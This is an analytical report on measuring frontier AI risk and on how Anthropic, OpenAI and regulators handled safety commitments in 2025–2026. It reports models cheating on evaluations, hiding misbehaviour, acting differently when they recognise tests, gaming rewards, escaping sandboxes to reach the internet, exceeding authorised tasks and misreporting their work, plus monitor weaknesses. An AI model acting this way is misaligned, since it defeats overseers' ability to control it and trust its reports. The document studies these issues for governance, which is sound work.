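Researchers have checked one set of expert forecasts against an experiment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, in which 153 people with little laboratory experience worked without instruction for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks modeled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which ran without their safety filters, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

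Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed them. The forecast for the AI group was about five times the actual rate.

So few people finished that Hong and colleagues could learn little from the completion rates. They calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. A similar trial would need a little over 300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting such an effect. After seeing the low completion rates, they chose a statistical model that combined the results of all five tasks. With it, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

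The forecasters had expected AI to make completion 2.25 times as likely, which is within that interval. They were clearly wrong about the level of success, but the trial was too small to show whether they were also wrong about the relative effect.

The top of the interval is only about 3.5 times the bottom, so a trial like this can estimate uplift more precisely than the example above estimated its other factors. But developers usually want to know how much danger their model adds, and on these figures AI could reduce the success rate by 26% or increase it by 162%, so the researchers can't rule out that it added nothing. The trial also doesn't help estimate the other factors in a scenario model, such as how many people would attempt an attack and how many would die.

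The completion rate was also a poor proxy for progress. A larger share of the AI group completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers monitored within the tasks, and the group successfully grew cells about six days sooner. A developer that tracked only completion would have seen no benefit from AI, but one that tracked the steps could have noticed that novices were getting further. A developer that relied on written biology tests, however, would probably have overestimated the help, since models did very well on those tests but participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

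The result also goes out of date quickly. Hong and colleagues published it in February 2026, six months after the trial ended, and by then developers had released newer models. They caution against using it as a worst-case estimate, because models and people's skill at using them will improve. A developer that wanted to track uplift would have to repeat the trial regularly, each time with many more participants than the original.

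### Capability tests that stop giving clear answers

Developers usually test models directly, which is quicker than running a trial with people. One widely used measure of this kind is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. METR (2026) couldn't settle on an estimate for a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because the result depended on how METR treated the model's cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

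| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Too long for the tests to measure reliably |

If a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, the choice of rule would have determined whether the developer had to add them. METR considers none of the figures a robust measurement. It still concluded, based on the model's other test scores and the general trend in AI, that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research. That conclusion may well be right, but it is a judgement about the evidence, not a measurement that a board could compare with a target.

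Anthropic had a similar problem in February 2026, when it placed Claude Opus 4.6 below its threshold for automated research after assessments it admitted were more subjective than it would like. According to a passage from Anthropic's system card quoted in *The Memo* (lifearchitect, 2026), the model had achieved top scores on most of the company's automated tests, so those tests couldn't show that it was below the threshold. Estimates in the same passage of how much the model raised productivity ranged from 30% to 700%.

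In practice, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In its original review of the same Anthropic report, published in May, METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. It criticised the small sample, the wording and the limited choice of answers, and noted that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported since the release that the model was automating research in a major field. The evidence from after the release wasn't available to Anthropic when it decided whether to release the model.

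Anthropic found a sensible way to rely less on its subjective judgement. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every model beyond Opus 4.5 that met the standard for models above the threshold. Anthropic explained that it did this so that complying with its policy wouldn't depend on difficult assessments of what a model could do. Other developers could apply the same rule to safeguards by treating a model as above a threshold unless they can show it is below. This costs more, but a developer can estimate the cost much better than it can estimate the risk.

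Another problem with scenario models is that the estimated risk will stop rising once AIs can solve every benchmark task at the first attempt, even if they keep improving. Analysts would then need harder tests and a new round of expert estimates. By February 2026, Opus 4.6 could solve nearly all of Cybench with 30 attempts at each task, according to *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a forum post about its system card. That score isn't comparable with the 55% that SaferAI used for Claude Sonnet 4.5, because SaferAI's models assume a single attempt. An AI with a 10% chance of solving a task in one attempt has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 30.

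Different proxies can also give conflicting results. In August 2026, Anthropic reported on an internal model that was only 1.5 points ahead on a general capability index, which thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* equates to about a month of progress. But the model improved sharply on a test of whether it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. thezvi suspects that the index understates the model's abilities, because Anthropic hadn't trained it in a full range of general skills. A developer should therefore choose a proxy close to the danger in question, since an index of general ability could miss most of the change in a model's ability to automate research.

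### Models that recognise a test

A test of behaviour is only useful if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Anthropic checked this for Opus 4.6 by suppressing the model's internal signs of recognising a test. The model then became modestly more willing to follow harmful instructions and help with misuse, according to the system card quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic's ordinary tests may therefore have understated how often the model would misbehave in real use. The company also offered a less worrying explanation, that the model may spot misuse partly by asking whether a request is a test. If so, it would also ask this about real requests, and the suppression itself caused the worse behaviour.

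METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment. It was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported Sol's cheating and attempts to hide misbehaviour, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. But METR might become more worried if future models showed much less bad behaviour, since those models could have learned to avoid detection.

This is a serious problem for using misbehaviour as a key risk indicator. If a developer meets a target of halving the rate of deception in its tests, the model may have become more honest or better at hiding its dishonesty. Training the model until it passes could make the second explanation more likely. METR thinks outsiders can't tell which has happened from ordinary tests before release, and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

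Tests of most other safeguards don't have this weakness. A lock on a server room works the same way whether or not it is being tested. Attackers can still find methods that the testers missed.

### Which risks could carry a tracked target now

| Risk | Level of risk | Relative change | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common cybercrime | Only within a wide range | Yes, for steps the developer controls | Yes |
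| Theft of model weights | No | Roughly | Yes, for security |
| Help with biological weapons | No | Partly, through trials and tests of safeguards | Yes, for safeguards |
| Sabotage or loss of control | No | No | Only for controls that work without the model's cooperation |

Common cybercrime is the best candidate for tracking risk against a target. Phishing and ransomware attacks happen often enough for researchers to count some of them, and the scenario models show which factors to investigate. A developer could promise to halve the share of malicious requests that its models help with, and have outside testers check this every quarter with new attempts. It couldn't yet promise to keep the resulting losses below a certain amount, because criminals don't report their failures or which AI they used. Better records would help more than better mathematics, but Ziosi and colleagues describe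 the monitoring of AI systems after release as largely voluntary and fragmented.

For theft of model weights, a developer could set a target for what share of simulated break-ins its staff detect, and how quickly. It would need to run enough simulations, since ten a year would be too few to test well whether staff catch nine out of ten. The simulations would also need to include the methods of the attackers the developer is most worried about.

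Biological weapons need a more cautious rule, because even a good trial leaves a wide interval around its estimate. A developer could promise extra safeguards unless a trial shows, with 95% confidence, that its model less than doubles a novice's chance of success. The models in the trial by Hong and colleagues would fail this test, because the central estimate is about 1.4 but the interval extends to 2.62. The developer would then have to add the safeguards or pay for a larger trial, so it wouldn't benefit from weak evidence. It could track the safeguards by measuring how often skilled testers get past them.

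Developers can't measure the risk of sabotage or loss of control well enough to track it against a target, and observing less misbehaviour isn't good evidence of improvement. A developer can still track how much of its models' internal activity it monitors. It can also have staff plant examples of sabotage in that activity and count how many the monitors catch. Neither measure relies on a model revealing its intentions, although a capable model might hide sabotage better than the staff do.

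A developer also could not track one target for all of these risks. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' frameworks mostly judge each risk separately, and that it is unclear how to add up harms as different as financial losses, deaths and the erosion of trust. Even if every harm were measured in dollars, the risk with the widest range would dominate the total. If cybercrime costs between $4 million and $220 million a year and a catastrophe costs between $1 million and $10 billion, halving cybercrime could prevent more than $100 million of damage a year but would barely change the upper end of the total.

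## Whether developers keep to targets that become costly

A developer's promise to halve the share of malicious requests its models help with becomes harder to keep when the filters start to block paying customers, or when the work takes engineers away from the next product. Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have both given up staff time or computing power, or delayed launches, for safety. These cases give some evidence of whether developers accept such sacrifices, and whether they do so because of what they have published. Most of that evidence comes from the companies themselves.

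### Anthropic's ASL-3 protections

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the safeguards of its third AI Safety Level, ASL-3, which it had never applied to a released model. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company activated the safeguards because it couldn't rule out that Opus 4 had this ability, though it hadn't determined that it did.

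When Anthropic announced the safeguards, it explained that its policy required the higher standard for any model it hadn't yet found to be sufficiently far below the threshold, so uncertainty led to more protection. After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company had already decided to protect its next most advanced model whether or not tests showed this was necessary, partly so that staff could begin learning from their mistakes.

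The main safeguard against misuse was a set of AI filters that checked users' messages and Claude's replies in real time and blocked information useful for biological weapons. Staff generated examples of prohibited, borderline and harmless uses and trained the filters on them. Staff focused on universal jailbreaks, which are methods that reliably get past all of a model's safeguards, because someone building a weapon would need help many times over a long period. Anthropic offered rewards to outsiders who found such methods and aimed to strengthen its filters within days or weeks of each discovery.

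The company also added more than 100 security controls. An employee who wants access to model weights needs a physical key, a justification and a second person's approval, and the access expires after a limited time. Another control limits how quickly data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Weights are very large files, so a low enough limit would give staff time to notice a theft. As a hypothetical example, if a model's weights took up one terabyte and the limit were one megabyte a second, stealing them would take more than 11 days.

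These measures required staff time from Anthropic and moderate extra computing for the filters, which sometimes blocked customers' legitimate requests. Under the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic also expected that 5–10% of employees would have to work on security, a rare example of a resource commitment with a number. It reported 5.2%, but that figure included people in "security-adjacent roles". If more than one in 26 of the people counted did only adjacent work, the share dedicated to security was below 5%.

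The commitment probably caused much of this work, and the filters are the best evidence of that. Anthropic already had good commercial reasons to protect its weights from theft, but filters for biological weapons content bring in little revenue and annoy legitimate researchers. Filters also require cooperation across a company, from the engineers who run the model to the staff who decide which customers get exemptions, and people cooperate more readily when the next launch depends on the filters.

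However, Anthropic made the security standard easier to meet just before it applied. On 14 May, eight days before the release of Opus 4, the company stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders, which it defined as people who have or can request access to systems that process model weights. Outsiders don't know how many employees this covers, so they can't tell how much easier the standard became or whether Anthropic could have met the old one.

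One critic complained in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that the company had released a model it classified as risky "without meeting requirements it previously promised". A reader asked whether Anthropic had technically broken its commitment, given that it had changed the commitment first. The distinction matters little to anyone who relied on the original wording. If a company can amend a standard the week before it applies, it can usually avoid a requirement without technically breaking its commitment.

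The case also doesn't show what Anthropic would have done if the safeguards hadn't been ready. The company later dropped its general commitment to pause, before it had to meet the much harder requirements of the next level.

### What interrupted work in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both interrupted important work several times in 2026, for different reasons.

| Action | When | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
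| Anthropic moves about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy | April to early summer | Its security team's judgement that defences were falling behind |
| Anthropic freezes changes to its training environments | About a month from April | Faults it found in its own training |
| OpenAI pauses some training of models intended for release | Two weeks in the summer | Mainly an incident in July |
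| OpenAI stops work on Astra that doesn't meet new security requirements | From 7 August | A published capability threshold |
| Anthropic pauses some cyber tests and higher-risk training | Several weeks in the summer | Incidents it disclosed in July |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | An incident on 20 September |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | Test results below an internal standard for release |

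The company itself made the decision each time. Only the restrictions on Astra followed directly from a capability threshold that the developer had published in advance.

### OpenAI and the Critical threshold

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. It paused any work on Astra that didn't yet meet its new security requirements, and began monitoring the model whenever it acted as an agent, including during training and testing.

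The threshold had at least one clear effect. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that the company required for reinforcement learning and tool-using tests of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra might be Critical, OpenAI extended the requirement to all other work in which Astra used tools. This monitoring needed about 20% extra computing, so the threshold required resources beyond the general response to the July incident.

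The two-week training pause is harder to attribute. In July, agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests compromised another company's systems. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on tasks that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which work could resume. On 18 August, it gave both the incident and Astra's possible Critical rating as reasons for slowing down. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, describes the pause as a response to the incident, meant to harden its training systems. The incident and the possible Critical rating came within weeks of each other, so nobody can tell whether the threshold alone would have led to a pause.

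OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also has a stricter rule for Critical models, which requires the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August, OpenAI let some training and testing of Astra continue if it met the new security requirements. On 1 September, 25 days after its first announcement, OpenAI declared Astra Critical and, in the same post, declared the safeguards good enough for release. OpenAI therefore never called a model Critical while admitting that it lacked sufficient safeguards for it.

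This may mean that the safeguards were ready in time. But a company that controls the date of both decisions can always make the second come no later than the first. Anthropic's rule for ASL-3 was stricter on this point, because the company had to act as soon as it couldn't rule out that a model had reached the threshold. Under an equivalent rule, OpenAI would have had to meet the full Critical standard from 7 August.

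The evidence for the safeguards was substantial. In jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, so Astra let through about a fifth as many. OpenAI also gave both models very hard tasks that they could cheat on by attacking nearby systems. Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted such attacks in 56% of these tests, while Astra never did. But OpenAI hadn't said beforehand what score would be sufficient.

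OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, soon found that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Both claims can be accurate, since the tests were different, but a board that saw only OpenAI's tests would have had too favourable an impression of Astra.

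Meeting the threshold also made the product less convenient. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and at first it limited the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow or stop it, even when the work had nothing to do with cybersecurity. OpenAI accepted these delays and restrictions, but it alone judged whether they were sufficient.

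### The September pause

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to work offline gained limited access to the internet during training. Mint reports that the monitoring system alerted staff after 15 minutes and that staff stopped the run about two and a half hours after the alert. Under the rules OpenAI had described in August, staff who received the most serious type of alert were supposed to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. If this alert was of that type, they stopped the run about two hours late.

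Response time is a useful key control indicator because a developer can measure it exactly. OpenAI's target for raising an alert was also 30 minutes, and the system easily met it. The delay came afterwards, when people had to decide, so a target that covered only the alert would not have measured it.

OpenAI then stopped training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had taken further precautions. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services, and they reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and tightened its network restrictions before it resumed training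 on 1 October.

The company explained that it hadn't found a route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors. That is a fairly weak condition for ending a pause, since it allows routes that take some effort to exploit. The promise to take further precautions was weaker, because almost any improvement would satisfy it. A better commitment would have stated in advance what the agents had to fail to do and how many attempts they would get.

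In October, OpenAI disclosed that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found several weaknesses in its internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards on its products, but METR and Redwood said they hadn't verified the fixes. The company had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

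After the August pause, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner said that "pacing the frontier" has less to do with a fixed delay than with developers giving themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported. This suits a risk target well, because a developer should stop until it meets the target. But if the developer hasn't said what the standard is, it can resume whenever competition makes it unwilling to wait longer and claim that it has done enough. The people who make that judgement can also change. OpenAI's head of safety systems and two others who had led safety teams there had recently left.

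### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch the model in October and build it into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex.

In the internal tests that led OpenAI to shelve the release, the model sometimes went beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them, and in some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). OpenAI said this model was not the one involved in the incident on 20 September. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that a model that persists with difficult tasks is more useful but may also be more likely to continue when it should stop and ask.

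This is the best evidence in either company's record that a frontier developer will give up a planned launch because of a safety test. But OpenAI probably gave up less than it seems. It had begun selling GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, so its customers already had a very capable model. An assistant that misreports its own work is also a worse product, so the company had a commercial reason to hold the planned model back. A harder test of a developer's commitment would be a model that behaves perfectly for its users and endangers only other people.

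GPT-6.1 Astra failed a standard for how a model behaves, which is separate from the capability levels in the Preparedness Framework. Without a published pass mark, outsiders can't check whether OpenAI applies the same standard to the next model. Suppose GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its authority in 4% of tests and its successor does so in 3%. OpenAI could release the successor because it had improved, or hold it back because the limit was always 2%, and either decision would look consistent to outsiders.

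Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be responsible for making it. A regulator could hardly have forced the company to shelve the model based on a test that only OpenAI had defined.

### Anthropic's transfer of engineers

No published target required Anthropic to make its largest transfer of staff. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company's security team decided in early April that Anthropic's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its new models were attractive to well-resourced attackers, and its own staff were using far more autonomous agents than its access controls were designed for. The team directed a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research, where necessary.

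About 150 product engineers moved to work on security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers switched from training new models to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. If all 150 engineers stayed for three months, the transfer took about 37 person-years of work, not counting the researchers or the delayed features.

Anthropic disclosed the transfer on 31 August, together with its response to incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. The engineers had started moving in April, as Fortune (2026) also reported, before Anthropic disclosed the first of those incidents on 30 July. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported the transfer and the response side by side, so readers could easily assume that the incidents had caused the transfer.

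Unlike most resource promises, the transfer tied staff to a result. Anthropic set strict exit criteria, and each team had to meet them before its members could return to their old work, no matter how long they had worked on the transfer. Most teams had met their criteria by early summer. Anthropic hasn't released the criteria in detail, so the public can't tell how demanding they were.

The transfer also shows that a developer can put an unpublished goal ahead of a published one. In May, while this effort was under way, Anthropic postponed the secure mock-up on its Roadmap. That may well have been the right priority, but it suggests that the judgement of a security team backed by senior management influenced Anthropic's spending more than a date on its website did.

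Even so, the effort missed an important weakness. Anthropic concluded that it had overlooked evaluations, especially those that outside companies ran on its models. The incidents happened in one such company's test environment, where a mistake had left internet access open. An auditor who counted the engineers would have found a large commitment of resources but not this gap.

The company had also interrupted training before any outside incident. In February, staff noticed a model learning to game its rewards, so they discarded three days of training and restarted from an earlier point. In April, Anthropic was producing reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains models, faster than it could check them, so it stopped changing them for about a month. During the freeze it found problems in more than 10% of the environments and fixed those before using them again.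 Neither action depended on a published threshold.

After the July incidents, Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and suspended higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It used the time to build a system that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test and alerts a person. Anthropic had resumed most of the training by the end of August, but kept some high-risk environments on hold until staff could review them or monitoring improved.

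Anthropic's later decision to postpone its next model's training until January was also voluntary, since its policy wouldn't have stopped it from going ahead in November.

### Who outside the company can enforce a target

Anthropic distinguishes a company's own decisions to put safety before speed from an industry-wide process. It wants the industry to coordinate the pace of development through a lawful mechanism that others can verify. Several laws and agreements now give outsiders a limited role.

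| Instrument | Does it demand a risk target? | Does it demand resources? | Main outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Partly: a ceiling that the developer chooses and justifies | Yes, but no stated amount | European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | No | No | State attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | No | State regulators and attorney general |
| Illinois' audit law | No | No | Independent auditors |
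| White House accord | No | No | External auditors, with no legal penalty |
| Pledges on embedded evaluators | No | No | Evaluators working inside the company |

### The European Code of Practice

The European Union comes closest to requiring both a target and resources. Its AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which are roughly those large enough to affect society as a whole. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply whether or not a developer signs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, so it has to demonstrate compliance in some other way.

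Under Measure 4.1 of the safety and security chapter, a developer defines measurable tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one that its model hasn't reached. The tiers must refer to the model's capabilities, and may also refer to how the model tends to behave or to an estimate of the risk. The developer then explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why this method ensures that the risk is acceptable. It can use criteria other than tiers for some risks, but not for the four that the Code specifies: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

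A developer could comply with the Code by setting either a 1% annual limit on the chance of a given disaster or capability thresholds like OpenAI's, so the Code doesn't settle the dispute between those two approaches. It does require an argument connecting the thresholds to the risk, which Ziosi and colleagues found missing from most frameworks. Like ISO 31000, the Code doesn't require a company to state what level of risk it would prefer.

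The same measure requires a safety margin to allow for improvements in the model after testing, tests that understate its abilities, and safeguards that attackers get around. For example, if a tier begins at a score of 60% on a hacking test, and earlier tests of this kind have understated models' abilities by up to 10 percentage points, the developer could treat any model that scores above 50% as having reached the tier. The Code requires the margin to be appropriate but doesn't specify its size.

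Under Measure 4.2, a developer may continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable. If they are unacceptable, or soon will be, it must act before going ahead, for example by adding safeguards or restricting access, and then reassess the risks. This is much closer to a commitment to pause than anything in Anthropic's current policy, although the developer still judges whether the risks are acceptable.

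Measure 1.1 requires developers to forecast when a model will exceed the highest tier their existing models have reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions. These forecasts are useful for budgeting. If a developer expects to reach the next cyber tier in six months, and its security team needs nine months to prepare, the directors know now that they must hire more people or plan for a three-month delay. A forecast with a date would also have made it harder for OpenAI to leave rewriting its Preparedness Framework so late.

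Measure 8.2 of the Code requires senior management to oversee the allocation of staff, money, information and computing power to the people responsible for managing systemic risks, in amounts appropriate to those risks. "Appropriate" is as vague as the "sufficient resources" promised at Seoul, since it could describe 5% of a company's staff or 20%. But the Code does list computing power separately from money, which matters because a safety team with a generous budget can still be refused computing power, as OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly was.

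The main difference from Seoul is that, since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, that is €900 million, which is large enough for a board to weigh against the cost of safeguards.

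These powers would help most where a developer has written down a specific target. If OpenAI's framework included the pass mark that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, the Commission could ask for the successor's score, before or after its release in Europe, and compare it with that mark. If the framework promised only to minimise risk sufficiently, the Commission would have to show for itself that the safeguards were inadequate, and it would need staff who understand the tests about as well as the company does.

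### American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company identifies capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk and how it reduces that risk. But the company chooses the thresholds and safeguards, and the law doesn't require it to state an acceptable level of risk or to spend any particular amount on reducing it.

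The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A company with annual revenue of $30 billion takes in that much in about 18 minutes, so the fine alone won't persuade it to delay a profitable model. Bad publicity or a court's finding that the company misled people might matter more, since the law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a company is following its framework.

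A developer that materially changes its framework has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If Anthropic loosened a security standard today as it did in May 2025, it would have to explain the change publicly, but it could still make the change eight days before a launch and publish its reasons afterwards.

It's also unclear which promises California could enforce. OpenAI's rule about halting development of Critical models is in its Preparedness Framework, but the company explains how it complies with the state's law in a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework. A court might decide that the law requires OpenAI to follow the halting rule, or that the rule is an internal policy the law doesn't cover. Developers could remove the doubt by stating which of their documents they regard as binding.

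In August, OpenAI called for California to update the law to require developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and testing, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. The 2026 incidents happened at those stages, before any public release. If California adopted the proposal, every large developer would have to pay for monitoring like that OpenAI had just introduced. The law would then require a control, but each developer would still decide what level of risk to accept.

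New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That prohibition would have been the closest thing to a risk limit in these state laws. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the act much closer to California's law. It now requires developers to publish frameworks and report incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

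Illinois takes a different approach by requiring independent audits. An auditor could have answered several of the questions left open by the cases above, such as how many of Anthropic's staff were dedicated to security in 2025. But what auditors can verify depends on what a developer's framework promises. They can check the payroll if it promises that 5% of staff will work on security, but if it promises an acceptable level of risk, they can check only that the right people met and signed the right documents.

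### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Its internal controls and outside audits resemble those that protect a company's financial accounts. But financial auditors work to common accounting standards and can refuse to approve accounts that break them, while the accord includes no equivalent standard for risk. Nobody can sue or fine a company for ignoring the accord.

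Embedded evaluators could give outsiders much better information. In September, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment. Evaluators at OpenAI with the access Anthropic plans to give could have seen when staff first suspected that Astra was Critical and what work continued after that. They could also verify repairs, which METR and Redwood had not done when they reported OpenAI's weaknesses in October.

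How much the evaluators can enforce will depend on the terms of their arrangement with the company. A company has considerable influence over what evaluators write if it chooses them, pays them and can end the arrangement. If it can redact their reports, it also controls which findings the public can check, as METR's review of Anthropic showed. Under these pledges, the evaluators cannot block a release or a training run.

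They could still make a published target enforceable if they were allowed to tell a regulator directly when a company missed it. The European Commission can act on such information, and a California prosecutor could use it to show that a company hadn't followed its framework. But the company would first have to put a specific target in the framework, and the law currently lets it publish a vague one.
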